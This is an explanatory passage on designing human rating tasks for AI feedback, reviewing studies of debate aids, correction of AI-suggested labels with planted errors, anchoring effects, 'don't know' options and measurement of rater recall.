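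In the DeepMind study, raters who saw a one-round debate scored 64.9%, while raters without help scored 67.3%, a difference that was not significant. The debate didn't cause over-reliance on the AI, but it didn't help when the AI was right either. It was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and raters may have ignored much of it. Raters who saw only the evidence did significantly better. Debate therefore seems useful mainly as a replacement for a one-sided argument.

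### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Many companies have an AI suggest a label and ask a person to correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had suggested the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some. Experts had supplied the correct values.

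| Planted error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

People could find the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. For the last kind, they had to understand a rule, such as one requiring a figure to cover the whole company. Every participant had the rules on screen, so having the evidence was not enough when they also had to interpret it.

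Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the full statistical analysis. A developer who wants to catch as many errors as possible should make flagging easy and ask someone else to supply the correction.

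People with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. They may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that making raters more sceptical would help. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, which fits the DeepMind result.

AI suggestions can also change labels when there is no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in conversations about health and local communities. People who saw AI suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the AI's. The AI appeared more accurate when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

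### Changing the task itself

Researchers have tested changes to the rating task much less than they have tested assistants. One of the more promising changes is to ask raters to check each claim before they judge the whole answer. The best evidence for this is that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave overall scores that matched errors more closely when they had first checked for particular faults. But no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to check either claims or whole answers and then compared how many errors they found. Jain and colleagues used single sentences mainly because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for them. Checking claims also takes longer and can miss answers that mislead by omitting facts or by the order of true statements, so raters would still need to read the whole answer.

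Asking raters to score accuracy separately from overall preference is sensible, but this recommendation also hasn't been tested directly. McAleese and colleagues describe two code reviews that show why it might matter. One finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes only two trivial complaints, both correct. From a single preference label, a developer can't tell whether a rater chose the first for its usefulness or the second for its accuracy. The researchers therefore asked for separate scores for completeness, invented or trivial bugs, and overall helpfulness. With separate scores, a developer could penalise the wrong date in the Suez example even when a rater preferred Answer B, provided the rater had noticed the error.

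A "cannot tell" option could keep some guesses out of the training data. In the earlier calculation, 20% of raters noticed an error and chose the correct answer, while 70% of the others preferred the wrong answer's style. The correct answer won 44% of comparisons. Suppose half of the raters who missed the error had instead said that they couldn't judge accuracy, and the developer left out their votes. The correct answer's share would become

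(0.20 + 0.40 × 0.30) / (0.20 + 0.40) = 0.53

The improvement from offering a "don't know" option depends on raters recognizing when they don't know. Raters who believe a false statement have no reason to choose it. The form should offer "don't know" separately from "tie", which means that the rater considers the answers equally good.

Researchers have little evidence on how options such as "I don't know" or "partly true" affect raters' accuracy. The DeepMind raters could say that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the instructions discouraged this and the researchers counted it as a wrong answer. In Popp and colleagues' study, two of the five people who chose between yes, no and "I don't know" wanted an option for partly true statements. That option might suit a long answer with one wrong date, but it would need a definition, or raters could use it for anything they hadn't checked.

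Planted errors are the best-supported of these design choices, at least for measuring accuracy. A developer who knows where the errors are can calculate what share of them each rater finds, without needing an expert. In the CriticGPT study, raters also agreed more about which critiques were better when they had a description of a known bug. However, planted errors may differ from natural ones. Contractors in that study made their bugs subtle partly by checking that an AI critic sometimes missed them, and these bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than natural bugs that earlier raters had caught.

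Easy test questions can identify raters who aren't paying attention, but not those who accept a plausible mistake. Schroeder and colleagues hid two easy questions among each person's tasks, chosen because nearly everyone had agreed on the answers in an earlier exercise. About 12% of the responses to these questions were wrong, and AI suggestions didn't significantly change that rate, even though they clearly changed people's other labels.

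A developer also needs many planted errors to judge one rater. If a rater catches 5 of 25, the measured recall is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 39%. If the rater catches 20 of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. Telling raters which planted errors they missed might help them improve, but none of these studies tested this feedback.
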